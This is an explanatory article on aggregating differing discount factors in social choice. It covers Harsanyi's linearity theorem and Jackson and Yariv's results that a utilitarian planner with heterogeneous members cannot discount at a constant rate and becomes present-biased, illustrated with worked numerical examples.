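# Aggregating different time preferences: Harsanyi's linearity theorem and the Jackson–Yariv impossibility results

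## Discounting, agreement and the planner's task

Two people who share a savings account must agree on one plan for spending it, even when one of them cares more about the distant future than the other. Economists call this problem the aggregation of time preferences. Legislatures face it when they vote on budgets, as do governments when they weigh the cost of a power station now against its output decades later. The subject lies between the theory of economic growth and social choice theory, which studies how a group's ranking of options can follow from the rankings of its members. The central difficulty is that two modest demands conflict when members discount the future at different rates. The group's plan should respect whatever all the members agree on, and the group should discount at a steady rate, as each member does. Only a plan that follows one member alone can meet both demands.

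### One savings plan, two discount factors

Suppose Ruth and Omar will live together for three decades and share everything they buy. On an even plan, they spend $25,000 every year. On a saving plan, they spend $16,000 a year in the first decade, $25,000 in the second and $49,000 in the third, because a return of about 5 per cent a year turns each $9,000 they put aside into $24,000 twenty years later. Each plan is a consumption stream, a list of what they consume in each period.

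Instantaneous utility is the value a person gives to one period's consumption, before any discounting. Suppose Ruth and Omar both measure it by the square root of yearly spending in thousands of dollars. The even plan then gives each of them utilities of 5, 5 and 5, and the saving plan gives 4, 5 and 7. The square root reflects that an extra thousand dollars matters less to people who already spend a lot. This is separate from patience, and Ruth and Omar do not differ on it.

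They differ in their discount factors. The discount factor, written δ and usually between 0 and 1, is the number by which a person multiplies utility for each period of delay. An exponential discounter gives utility t periods ahead a weight of δ to the power t, and so values a whole stream at

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + … = Σ δᵗu(cₜ),

where cₜ is consumption in period t and u is instantaneous utility. Say that Ruth's factor is 0.9 per decade and Omar's is 0.6. Ruth values the saving plan at 4 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 7 = 14.17 and the even plan at 13.55, so she wants to save. Omar values the saving plan at 4 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.36 × 7 = 9.52 and the even plan at 9.8, so he does not. Saving costs one unit of utility now and brings two units two decades later, which is worth it for anyone whose δ is above about 0.71.

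Many economists use a discount rate r instead, where δ = 1/(1 + r). A higher factor means a lower rate and more patience. Ruth's rate is about 1.1 per cent a year and Omar's is about 5.2 per cent. These rates apply to utility and are distinct from the interest rate the account pays.

Gaps of this size are common. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a survey of the field by Pakhnin (2021), reports a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries made up 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience. Another study, of about 7,000 students in 53 countries, found annual discount rates ranging from 14 per cent in Australia to 1,567 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The higher figure is not a pure measure of the taste for having utility sooner, since answers to questions about money also reflect doubts about being paid and a present need for cash,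 but it is hard to attribute all the variation among people to these other factors.

A type is a party to a shared plan, described by one discount factor and one instantaneous utility. It can be a person, a group or a motive within one person. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives several examples. Spouses can differ because they expect to live for different lengths of time. One estimate from Canadian data gives the wife of a 65-year-old man an expected horizon about 50 per cent longer than her husband's. Legislators are at different points in their terms and represent districts with different needs. Within one person, one motive may favour an immediate reward while another favours longer-term benefits, and some neuroscientists believe that the brain processes such motives in parallel and then combines them. This last example is the most speculative, but the same mathematics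 applies to all of them.

### Why exponential discounting

Tjalling Koopmans showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) that the formula follows from a few conditions on how a person ranks streams. He assumed that the ranking is continuous, sensitive to what happens in a period, and stationary, that consumption in one period does not complement consumption in another, and that a best and a worst stream exist. Stationarity means that, at a given date, adding the same first period to the front of two streams does not change how the person ranks them. Informally, a person whose ranking is continuous, stationary and separable across periods discounts exponentially.

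Technicalities aside, separability lets us write the value of a stream as a sum, v₀(c₀) + v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + …, perhaps with a different function for each period. If we add an identical first period to the front of two streams, its contribution cancels in the comparison and everything else moves one period later, so the person now compares the streams by v₁(c₀) + v₂(c₁) + …. Stationarity requires this sum to rank streams exactly as the original did. Two such sums can give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So v₁ is some positive number times v₀, v₂ is the same number times v₁, and so on. If we call this number δ and write u for v₀, the sum becomes Σ δᵗu(cₜ).

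Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found that constant discounting can be derived from surprisingly little separability. It is enough that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on consumption after tomorrow; stationarity then extends this to all later periods. Koopmans had applied his conditions to every conceivable consumption stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker fixed this by covering only streams whose very remote future makes little difference to the ranking. Jackson and Yariv avoid the problem by capping consumption in each period.

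Both conditions are open to dispute. Separability rules out habits, and it rules out wanting a quiet week because last week was hectic. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge this restriction but keep it because it is standard and because an impossibility result is more striking when individual preferences are so well behaved. Stationarity is the condition that experiments most often contradict.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

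Stationarity concerns the ranking a person holds at one date. It is easy to confuse with two properties that compare rankings held at different dates. Time invariance holds when a person uses the same ranking of the future, counted from now, at every date. Time consistency holds when a plan that the person judges best today is still the one they judge best when later dates arrive. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated the three with choices between dated payments. Three questions of his kind are enough:

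- Question A, put in week 0: $100 now, or $105 in week 1?
- Question B, also put in week 0: $100 in week 4, or $105 in week 5?
- Question C, put in week 4: $100 now, or $105 in week 5?

A person with stationary preferences answers A and B alike, because B only delays both payments by four weeks. A person with time-consistent preferences answers B and C alike, because only the day of asking differs. A person with time-invariant preferences answers A and C alike, because both offer $100 at once or $105 after a week. Halevy observed that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if the answers to A and B match and the answers to B and C match, then the answers to A and C must match too, and the same reasoning works for any other two matches. His general proof applies this reasoning to arbitrary sums and dates.

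None of the three properties implies another on its own. Pakhnin gives three patterns of discounting, each of which has exactly one of the properties. The table applies these patterns to the questions. Dollars in the table stand for utility, and the weekly discount factor is 0.99 unless noted otherwise.

| How the person discounts | A | B | C | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In week 0 only, multiplies everything later by an extra 0.9 | $100 | $105 | $105 | Time consistency |
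| At every date, multiplies everything later by an extra 0.9 | $100 | $105 | $100 | Time invariance |
| Exponentially at each date, but the factor drops to 0.9 by week 4 | $105 | $105 | $100 | Stationarity |

The person in the middle row shows present bias, which means choosing the earlier, smaller reward when it is immediate but the later, larger one when both are postponed equally. In week 0 the delayed $105 is worth 105 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about $94, so the person prefers the immediate $100. If both payments are postponed by four weeks, the extra factor of 0.9 applies to each and doesn't affect the comparison, so the person prefers the $105. But when week 4 comes, the $100 is immediate and the person takes it.

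Halevy put such questions, with a range of later payments, to first-year students at the University of British Columbia. More than half made time-consistent choices, but only three-quarters of those students also had stationary preferences, as did about half of the time-inconsistent students. So a reversal over time does not prove present bias. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a 2017 blog post, argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. In his example, preferences about having wine on a particular day violate stationarity, yet the drinker and the drinker's later self agree about that day.

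An exponential discounter whose δ and u stay fixed has all three properties. When Ruth reaches the second decade, the rest of her original sum is 0.9 times the sum she would now write down, and multiplying the value of every option by 0.9 doesn't change their ranking. Because the properties occur together in the standard case, authors have often used one name for several of them. Jackson and Yariv call a ranking "time consistent" when it is stationary and when periods in which two streams are identical do not affect the comparison. Their definition therefore covers stationarity and separability, but not how rankings at different dates relate. In a footnote they say that their notion is similar to the usual one, which concerns plans that nobody overturns later, if streams are evaluated the same way in every period. That condition is time invariance. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective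 Intertemporal Choice*, object that any conclusion about broken plans depends heavily on it. They point out that Koopmans, writing with two colleagues in 1964, had warned that his postulates concerned "only one ordering", the one that guides decisions in the present. The objection is right about the definitions. A planner who is not stationary must lack time invariance, time consistency or both, so a failure of stationarity guarantees time inconsistency only when time invariance is assumed.

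### Agreement and the planner

A planner is a person or rule that ranks streams on behalf of all the types. A minimal requirement for a planner is the Pareto condition, also called unanimity: if every type prefers one stream to another, so does the planner. This condition doesn't settle the choice between Ruth and Omar's two plans, because they disagree. But suppose the account paid nearly 10 per cent a year, so that saving gave them $81,000 a year in the third decade, a utility of 9. Ruth would then value the saving plan at 15.79 and Omar at 10.24. Both would prefer it to the even plan, so the planner would have to prefer it too.

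Pareto indifference requires the planner to be indifferent between two options whenever every type is. Jackson and Yariv's version of unanimity includes this condition. It requires the planner to rank one stream at least as high as another whenever every type does, so if every type is indifferent between two streams, the planner must rank each at least as high as the other.

A planner is dictatorial if the planner's ranking is always that of one type. A dictatorial planner satisfies Jackson and Yariv's condition, because that type prefers whatever everybody prefers. Pakhnin states a stricter condition, under which the planner must share one type's preference when the others are indifferent. A dictatorial planner can violate this condition. Jackson and Yariv's weaker condition gives a stronger impossibility theorem, because it restricts the planner less.

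A rule that looks fair can make one person a dictator. A planner might always pick the stream with the higher minimum utility, out of concern for whoever is worse off. Ruth and Omar get the same instantaneous utility in every period, it is never negative, and Omar gives less weight than Ruth does to utility after the first decade. His total can therefore never exceed hers, so the minimum is always his and the planner does what he wants. A weighted sum, which multiplies each type's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results, takes both people's preferences into account. With weights of one half, it gives 11.85 to the original saving plan and 11.68 to the even one. John Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which a planner has to use such a sum.

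It also matters whether consumption is common, with all types sharing one stream, or private, with each type having its own. Pakhnin contrasts a meadow with a fishing ground. Villagers can divide the meadow into plots and graze them as patiently or impatiently as they like, but fish swim across any boundary, so the village needs a single harvest rate. Ruth and Omar could split their account, but they could hardly split a house, and nothing can be split between two motives in one person. Jackson and Yariv's common consumption also covers types who enjoy different things from a shared budget, as long as each can predict the utility that a given budget will bring them in a given period.

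### A mixed society has no constant rate

The problem arose in public investment. Stephen Marglin, in *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963), and Martin Feldstein, in *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis* (1964), studied how a government should compare projects whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Feldstein's examples include the choice between nuclear power, which is expensive to build and cheap to run, and conventional power, which is cheap to build and expensive to run. Heavy discounting favours the conventional plant, so the government has to decide whose discount rate to use.

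Both economists saw that a society whose members have different discount rates does not have a single constant rate. If a planner averages Ruth's and Omar's weights, utility one decade ahead gets a weight of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. A constant factor of 0.75 would give utility two decades ahead a weight of 0.75², or about 0.56, but the average of their actual weights is (0.81 + 0.36)/2 = 0.585. The planner's factor is therefore 0.75 over the first decade and 0.78 over the second. It keeps rising towards Ruth's 0.9 because Omar's weights shrink faster than hers and make up less and less of the average. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, prove a similar result for a group that lives off a common productive resource. If a single agent's best plan matches the group's efficient plan, that agent's discount rate must approach the lowest rate in the group in the long run.

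Averaging is only one way to combine two rankings, and for decades no one had ruled out a less obvious rule that would give a constant rate. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, ruled this out for private consumption. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), did the same for common consumption, with dictatorship as the only exception.

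## Harsanyi's theorem: why the planner must add up utilities

A planner could combine Ruth's and Omar's utilities by adding them, by multiplying them or by using only the lower one. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) found that only addition remains possible once the options include risk. He assumed that the people and the planner all use expected utility to rank lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. They give each outcome a number and value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived this formula from conditions on preferences. The main condition, independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two a person prefers.

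### Four outcomes and two coin tosses

Suppose Ruth wants a piano, Omar wants a canoe, and neither cares whether the other gets what they want. The table gives their utilities and the values two possible planners would assign.

| Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: piano only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: canoe only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

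Now compare two coin tosses. One leads to A or D, so they get everything or nothing. The other leads to B or C, so they get exactly one of the two things. Ruth has an even chance of a piano either way, and Omar has an even chance of a canoe, so both are indifferent. Pareto indifference then requires the planner to be indifferent too. If V is the planner's utility,

½V(A) + ½V(D) = ½V(B) + ½V(C), and so V(D) = V(B) + V(C) − V(A).

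Let b = V(A), w₁ = V(B) − V(A) and w₂ = V(C) − V(A). Then V(D) = b + w₁ + w₂, and the formula V = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ fits all four outcomes, where u₁ is Ruth's utility and u₂ is Omar's. It also fits other outcomes. Suppose a worn-out piano and a share in a canoe give Ruth and Omar utilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Both are indifferent between this outcome and a lottery that gives B with probability ½, C with probability ¼ and A with probability ¼. The planner must therefore value this outcome at b + 0.5w₁ + 0.25w₂.

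The minimum and the product both fail. Both give the toss between A and D a value of ½ and the toss between B and C a value of 0, so the planner prefers the first toss even though Ruth and Omar are indifferent. Calculating each person's expected utility first and then taking the minimum makes both tosses worth ½. But the planner then no longer maximises expected utility, because B and C are worth 0 each and an expected-utility maximiser never values a lottery above its best outcome.

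### The theorem and its proofs

In general, let u₁, …, uₙ be the expected-utility functions of n people and V that of the planner, all over the same lotteries. If Pareto indifference holds, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and b such that, for every lottery x,

V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + b.

The converse is immediate, because a planner of this form is indifferent whenever everybody is.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) gave a short proof in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*. A lottery's profile is the list of everyone's utilities from it. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same profile have the same value for the planner, so V is a function F of the profile alone. Mixing two lotteries mixes their profiles in the same proportion, so the set of available profiles is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Because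 the planner maximises expected utility, F(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λF(p) + (1 − λ)F(q) for any two profiles p and q and any λ between 0 and 1. On a convex set, only a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant has this property, so F must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

*More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (Border, 1985) also gives a geometric proof, based on a separating hyperplane. One version starts from the changes in utility that come from replacing one lottery with another, with the planner's change listed first. In the piano example, going from A to B gives (w₁, 1, 0) and going from A to C gives (w₂, 0, 1), and every other possible change lies in the plane spanned by these two. Pareto indifference rules out the direction (1, 0, 0), in which only the planner's utility changes. With more people, the possible changes still span a linear subspace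 that does not contain this direction, so some hyperplane contains the whole subspace but not the direction. The hyperplane's equation therefore has a non-zero coefficient on the planner's change, and dividing by that coefficient lets us write the planner's change as a weighted sum of the others.

Harsanyi's own proof assumed, without saying so, that for each person there is a pair of lotteries that matters only to that person, as the choice between A and B matters only to Ruth. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (first presented in 1996), Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border showed around 1980 that the theorem does not need this assumption. Coulhon and Mongin also found a faulty step in the proof Harsanyi published in 1977. Despite these errors in the proofs, the theorem is true as he stated it.

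### Signs and uniqueness of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows a spiteful planner. If V = u₁ − u₂, the planner prefers B to D because D also gives Omar his canoe. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) works out which forms of the Pareto condition exclude such a planner.

| Condition on the planner | Weights that describe the planner |
|---|---|
| Is indifferent whenever everyone is | Can have any sign |
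| Ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone does | Non-negative |
| Prefers x to y whenever everyone does | Non-negative and not all zero, if everyone agrees on at least one strict preference |
| Is indifferent whenever everyone is, and prefers x to y whenever someone does and nobody prefers y | All positive |

The third row needs its proviso because two people with exactly opposite preferences never both prefer anything, so the condition never applies and the planner can rank options by something that neither of them cares about. Only the condition in the last row excludes dictatorship, which gives one person a weight of 1 and everybody else a weight of 0. Coulhon and Mongin had doubted that this condition guarantees positive weights when one person's utility is itself a weighted sum of the others', but De Meyer and Mongin proved that a set of positive weights always exists.

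The weights are unique, for a given V and given individual utilities, exactly when each person prefers some lottery to another while everyone else is indifferent between the two. Harsanyi's unstated assumption is therefore needed for uniqueness. If Ruth and Omar had identical utilities, weights of 1 and 0 would describe the same planner as weights of ½ and ½. Their different discount factors prevent this by giving each of them such a pair of lotteries. Giving up 9 units of utility now for 10 units a decade later leaves Ruth as well off (−9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0) but lowers Omar's utility by 3. Giving up 6 units for 10 leaves Omar as well off but raises Ruth's utility by 3.

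### What could fix the weights

Uniqueness means that only one set of weights describes a given planner. It doesn't determine which weights a planner should choose, since every set of positive weights satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. Equal weights aren't an obvious default either, because an expected-utility function has no natural unit. If we multiply Omar's utility by ten and divide his weight by ten, the planner's ranking stays the same.

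Amartya Sen objected that the theorem also lets the weights vary with the utility functions, whereas a utilitarian would fix them in advance. Coulhon and Mongin answered by considering a rule that covers every possible set of expected-utility functions. If the value of an option depends only on the utility numbers that people get from it, the weights must be the same for every set. If swapping people's names makes no difference, the weights must also be equal. But the first condition assumes that a given number means the same thing whichever utility function it comes from, which a sceptic about comparisons between people would not accept.

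Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, take the scale from the context instead. They set each person's utility to 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then add the utilities. The scale therefore depends on which options are included. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on two restrictions: the planner's ranking of two options cannot depend on what else is on the menu, or on preferences about options that are not on the menu. Peitler and Schlag show that weakening the first restriction leads to a scale based on the menu, and weakening the second leads to a scale based on everything that is possible in the setting.

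This difference can change which plan wins. If the menu contains only Ruth and Omar's even plan and their original saving plan, each of them gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the plans tie. If the scale also covers the saving plan at 10 per cent interest, which both like best but can't have, the original saving plan gets 0.28 from Ruth and 0 from Omar. The even plan gets 0 from Ruth and 0.39 from Omar, so it wins. Adding their unscaled totals with equal weights favoured the original saving plan.

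Peitler and Schlag borrow a starker case from the economist David Pearce. Four children can have 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but only if a fifth child dies of a curable illness. If the planner's scale covers only these two options, the planner chooses the toys by four points to one. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for almost nothing, and the planner cures the fifth child. This is a strong reason to prefer the wider scale, although someone then has to decide which outcomes count as possible.

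### Streams without lotteries

Harsanyi's theorem applies directly to lotteries over consumption streams, provided that each type's discounted total is also its expected-utility function. This assumption means that the same instantaneous utility function determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time.

Jackson and Yariv reach the weighted sum without lotteries, under a different assumption. They suppose that the planner and all the types share one instantaneous utility function u, and that the planner values a stream at D₀u(c₀) + D₁u(c₁) + D₂u(c₂) + …, with any discount function D. They prove that this planner respects unanimity if and only if the planner's total is a weighted sum of the types' totals, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. The planner's discount function must then be the same weighted sum of theirs:

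Dₜ = w₁δ₁ᵗ + … + wₙδₙᵗ.

Lotteries are unnecessary here because every type's total and the planner's total are linear in the stream's list of utilities, one for each period. In Harsanyi's setting, that linearity comes from expected utility.

To see how the argument works, take a planner who multiplies everything after the first decade by an extra two-thirds and otherwise uses Ruth's factor of 0.9. This planner's weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.54. The second of these is the same as Omar's, so a weighted sum would have to put all its weight on him, but then the third would be 0.36. The mismatch allows us to find a change that both Ruth and Omar like and the planner rejects. Compare the even plan, with utilities of 5, 5 and 5, to a plan with utilities of 4.56, 6.5 and 4:

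| | Weights | Even plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 13.55 | 13.65 |
| Omar | 1, 0.6, 0.36 | 9.80 | 9.90 |
| Planner | 1, 0.6, 0.54 | 10.70 | 10.62 |

Jackson and Yariv prove that such a pair of streams exists whenever the planner's discount function is not a weighted sum of the types' discount functions. If the planner's function were linearly independent of theirs, we could choose streams that produce any combination of gains and losses, including a gain for every type and a loss for the planner.

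For this step they assume that u can take any real value, so that every list of utilities is possible. This conflicts with their cap on consumption, because a continuous utility function on a capped range is bounded. But the argument needs only small changes to a plan that lies well inside the limits, and small enough changes are always available. Because all the totals are linear, shrinking a change does not alter who gains and who loses from it. The shared u is a more serious restriction. When types value the same consumption differently, the argument for a weighted sum must use lotteries or impose further conditions on the planner.

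### Approximate agreement

A planner might respect agreement only roughly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) allows a margin ε, so that V(x) must be at least V(y) − ε whenever everyone ranks x at least as high as y. He proves that a planner meets this condition if and only if V stays within ε/2 of a constant plus some weighted sum of individual utilities with non-negative weights.

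The minimum rule from the piano example illustrates the result. Its worst violation is preferring the toss between A and D, worth ½, to the toss between B and C, worth 0, so it should lie within ¼ of a weighted sum. It does, since ½u₁ + ½u₂ − ¼ equals −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾ for the four outcomes and the minimum equals 0, 0, 0 and 1, a difference of exactly ¼ each time. The margin is meaningful only relative to the planner's scale. That scale runs from 0 to 1 here, so a margin of ½ is large, and a margin of 1 would permit anything.

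Over a short horizon, a planner with a constant discount factor can violate unanimous preferences by only a small margin. Suppose the planner applies a factor of 0.75 to Ruth and Omar's three decades, and utility in each decade lies between 0 and 10. The planner's weights differ from the equal average of Ruth's and Omar's only in the third decade, where the planner uses 0.5625 instead of 0.585. The two totals therefore differ by at most 0.225 on a scale from 0 to about 23, so if Ruth and Omar both prefer one plan, the planner can favour another by at most 1 per cent of the scale. The mismatch is larger over longer horizons. Ten decades ahead, the constant factor gives utility a weight of 0.056, while the average gives it 0.177, about three times as much.

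### Fair lotteries

In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's article, the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring the planner to maximise expected utility. Suppose Ruth and Omar can afford either the piano or the canoe, but not both, and the planner gives them equal weight. The planner is then indifferent between the two, and must regard a coin toss between them as no better than buying the piano. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Omar a chance of getting the canoe.

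Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists are not exempt from the rules of rational choice under risk. Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Going without a canoe after losing a fair toss may be less bad for Omar than going without because the planner picked Ruth. If so, these are different outcomes with different utilities, and the planner can favour the toss while still maximising expected utility. This reply works only if the people themselves care about fairness.

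A planner who values the toss for its own sake also has trouble sticking to the result. Once the coin has come up for Ruth, the planner again chooses between buying the piano and tossing a coin, and prefers to toss again for the same reason. The planner can stop by taking the earlier toss into account, but then past events affect how the planner ranks the remaining options.

Jackson and Yariv's argument does not involve lotteries, so Diamond's example does not apply to it directly, but a similar worry arises about taking turns. A planner who adds up discounted totals cares how much utility Ruth and Omar each get. But if Ruth had her way last decade, that gives the planner no separate reason to let Omar have his way in this one.

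### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether Harsanyi's sum has anything to do with utilitarianism. An expected-utility function describes how a person chooses between lotteries, and it need not measure how well off the person is. Suppose Ruth and Omar are both cautious about risks to their own welfare, so that each person's expected utility is the square root of their welfare. A planner with equal weights then values welfare levels of 0 and 64 at √0 + √64 = 8, and levels of 25 and 25 at √25 + √25 = 10. The planner prefers the second pair, although its total welfare is 50 rather than 64. This planner meets every condition of the theorem but does not maximise total welfare.

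Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the theorem's relevance by starting from an observer who already adds up welfare when there is no risk. They suppose that this observer's ranking extends to lotteries and satisfies Harsanyi's conditions there. The sum of welfare and the weighted sum of expected utilities must then rank riskless options identically. If people's utilities can vary independently enough, the two sums can do this only when their terms are proportional, apart from constants, as in the derivation of exponential discounting. The planner in the example could not be such an observer, because the two sums rank 0 and 64 differently. The defence is sound, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that welfare should be added up.

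We can leave much of this dispute open when combining time preferences, because whether a planner's ranking is a weighted sum and whether it has a constant discount rate are questions about its form. What the utilities measure becomes important when someone has to defend particular weights.

### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, but people often disagree about how likely things are. Mongin and Pivato regard this as a more general threat than Sen's objection, because the theorem extends badly to economists' standard framework, Leonard Savage's, in which each person has their own probabilities.

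Suppose Ruth puts the chance of a dry summer at 0.9 and Omar puts it at 0.6. If a planner adds their expected utilities, Ruth's utility gets a weight of 0.9 and Omar's 0.6 in a dry summer, but 0.1 and 0.4 in a wet one, so the planner favours Ruth if it is dry and Omar if it is wet. When their tastes differ too, generally no single probability and utility function together will reproduce the planner's preferences. Peitler and Schlag cite Mongin's proof that a planner facing such differences cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility. One remedy is to apply the Pareto condition only where people's beliefs agree. According to *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues showed that the planner's probabilities are then a weighted combination of people's probabilities, and the planner's utility function is a weighted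 combination of their utility functions.

Jackson and Yariv compare this problem with their own, in which periods replace uncertain events and discount factors replace probabilities. The comparison fails in the important case where people have the same tastes. If Ruth and Omar did, the planner could average their beliefs, put the chance of a dry summer at 0.75 and maximise expected utility, because an average of probabilities is still a probability. But an average of different exponential discount functions is not exponential.

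## A couple with discount factors 0.5 and 0.8: adding utilities produces present bias

Harsanyi's theorem requires a planner to add people's weighted utilities. If those people differ in patience, the planner's discount rate always falls with delay. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, illustrate this with a couple, Constantine and Patience. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They consume everything together, get the same instantaneous utility from it, and choose whichever option gives the larger sum of their discounted utilities.

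Suppose each partner can have 10 units of utility now or 15 next period. The immediate reward is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, and the later one is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards move one period further away, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15, as they do at every longer delay.

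At every delay, Constantine wants the 10 and Patience wants the 15. The delay changes only how much each of them has at stake, measured in utility discounted to the present.

| Periods until the earlier reward | Constantine's loss from waiting for the 15 | Patience's gain from waiting for the 15 | Couple's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.28 | 15 |
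| 3 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 15 |

Each period of delay halves Constantine's loss but reduces Patience's gain by only a fifth. He cares so little about the distant future that he hardly objects to the couple following her preferences about it.

### The averaged discount function

With weights that add up to 1, the planner's discount function is again Dₜ = w₁δ₁ᵗ + … + wₙδₙᵗ. The discount factor from one period to the next, Dₜ₊₁/Dₜ, is a weighted average of the individual factors, in which type i's share is wᵢδᵢᵗ/Dₜ. The share of the partner with the 0.8 factor is 50 per cent at the start, 62 per cent after one period and 72 per cent after two. The couple's factor therefore rises from 0.65 to 0.685, 0.716 and 0.741 over the first four periods.

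The couple wait for the 15 whenever this factor is above 10/15, or about 0.667, which it is from the second period on. If the later reward were 13, the factor would have to exceed 0.769, and the couple would prefer the 10 until it was five periods away. If the later reward were 12, they would never wait, because the factor never reaches 0.833.

As with Ruth and Omar, the factor approaches that of the most patient type, here 0.8, however small that type's weight is. If Patience had a weight of only 1 per cent, her share would still pass one half by the tenth period. Jackson and Yariv note that the same limit holds for many planners who combine the discounted totals in other smooth ways, as long as the planner's sensitivity to different people is not too extreme.

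### Proposition 1

Jackson and Yariv define present bias for streams that contain a single reward. Let V(x, t) be the planner's value for receiving x after t periods and nothing at any other time. The planner is present-biased if two conditions hold:

- For all rewards x and y, and all t ≥ 0 and k ≥ 1, if V(x, t) ≤ V(y, t + k), then V(x, t + 1) ≤ V(y, t + k + 1).
- For all t ≥ 1 and k ≥ 1, there are rewards x and y such that V(x, 0) > V(y, k) but V(x, t) < V(y, t + k).

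Postponing both rewards never makes the planner less willing to wait for the later one. For any wait between the rewards and any postponement, there is a pair of rewards whose ranking the planner reverses when both are postponed.

Jackson and Yariv's Proposition 1 applies when all types share one continuous, strictly increasing instantaneous utility function u. A planner who maximises a weighted sum of the types' utilities is present-biased if at least two types with different discount factors have positive weight.

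To prove this, set u(0) = 0, so that V(x, t) = Dₜu(x). The planner prefers to wait for y exactly when u(x)/u(y) is less than Dₜ₊ₖ/Dₜ, so we need to show that Dₜ₊ₖ/Dₜ rises with t. It is a product of k one-period factors, and each of these rises because

DₜDₜ₊₂ − Dₜ₊₁² = Σ wᵢwⱼ(δᵢδⱼ)ᵗ(δᵢ − δⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of types. The right-hand side is positive as soon as two types with positive weight have different factors. For Constantine and Patience at t = 0, both sides equal 0.0225. To find a reversal, we choose x and y so that u(x)/u(y) lies between Dₖ and Dₜ₊ₖ/Dₜ, which is possible because u is continuous.

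Adding utilities is only sure to produce present bias here because the couple share a utility function. Suppose the earlier reward is still worth 10 to each of them, but the later one is worth 23 to Constantine and only 11 to Patience. Now he wants to wait and she does not. The couple wait if the earlier reward is immediate, by 20.3 to 20, but take the earlier reward if both rewards are delayed by one more period, by 13 to 12.79, which is the opposite of present bias. Patience's influence still grows with delay, but here she wants the earlier reward.

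### From a spread of discount factors to hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists and economists often describe present bias with a hyperbolic discount function, in which the weight on utility t periods ahead is 1/(1 + t) or something similar. Jackson and Yariv derive exactly this function from a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the planner's discount function is

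Dₜ = ∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t).

The planner's discount factor is 1/2 over the first period, 2/3 over the second and 3/4 over the third, and it approaches 1 over later periods. Even ten people, with factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, come close to this pattern. Their average weights on the three periods after the present are 0.5, 0.3325 and 0.2488, compared with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from the formula.

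The same function can describe one person who is unsure of surviving to enjoy a reward. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, recount Sozou's result that if the risk of death is constant but unknown, and its possible values follow an exponential distribution, the expected discount function is hyperbolic. The calculation is the same because −ln δ has an exponential distribution when δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Martin Weitzman's gamma discounting extends the idea to a wider family of distributions.

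Cheung (2024) describes quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which has a constant rate apart from a premium on immediate rewards, as the leading model in behavioural economics. Averaging can produce this pattern too. Suppose nine people out of ten have the same discount factor δ and the tenth cares only about the present. A planner who weights them equally gives the present a weight of 1 and each later period t a weight of 0.9δᵗ, which is quasi-hyperbolic. In a variant by Jackson and Yariv, the people who care only about the present get a fixed satisfaction from consuming any amount now. The planner then acts as if delaying all consumption had a fixed cost, a pattern that Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter found in experiments.

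### Rescaling the utilities

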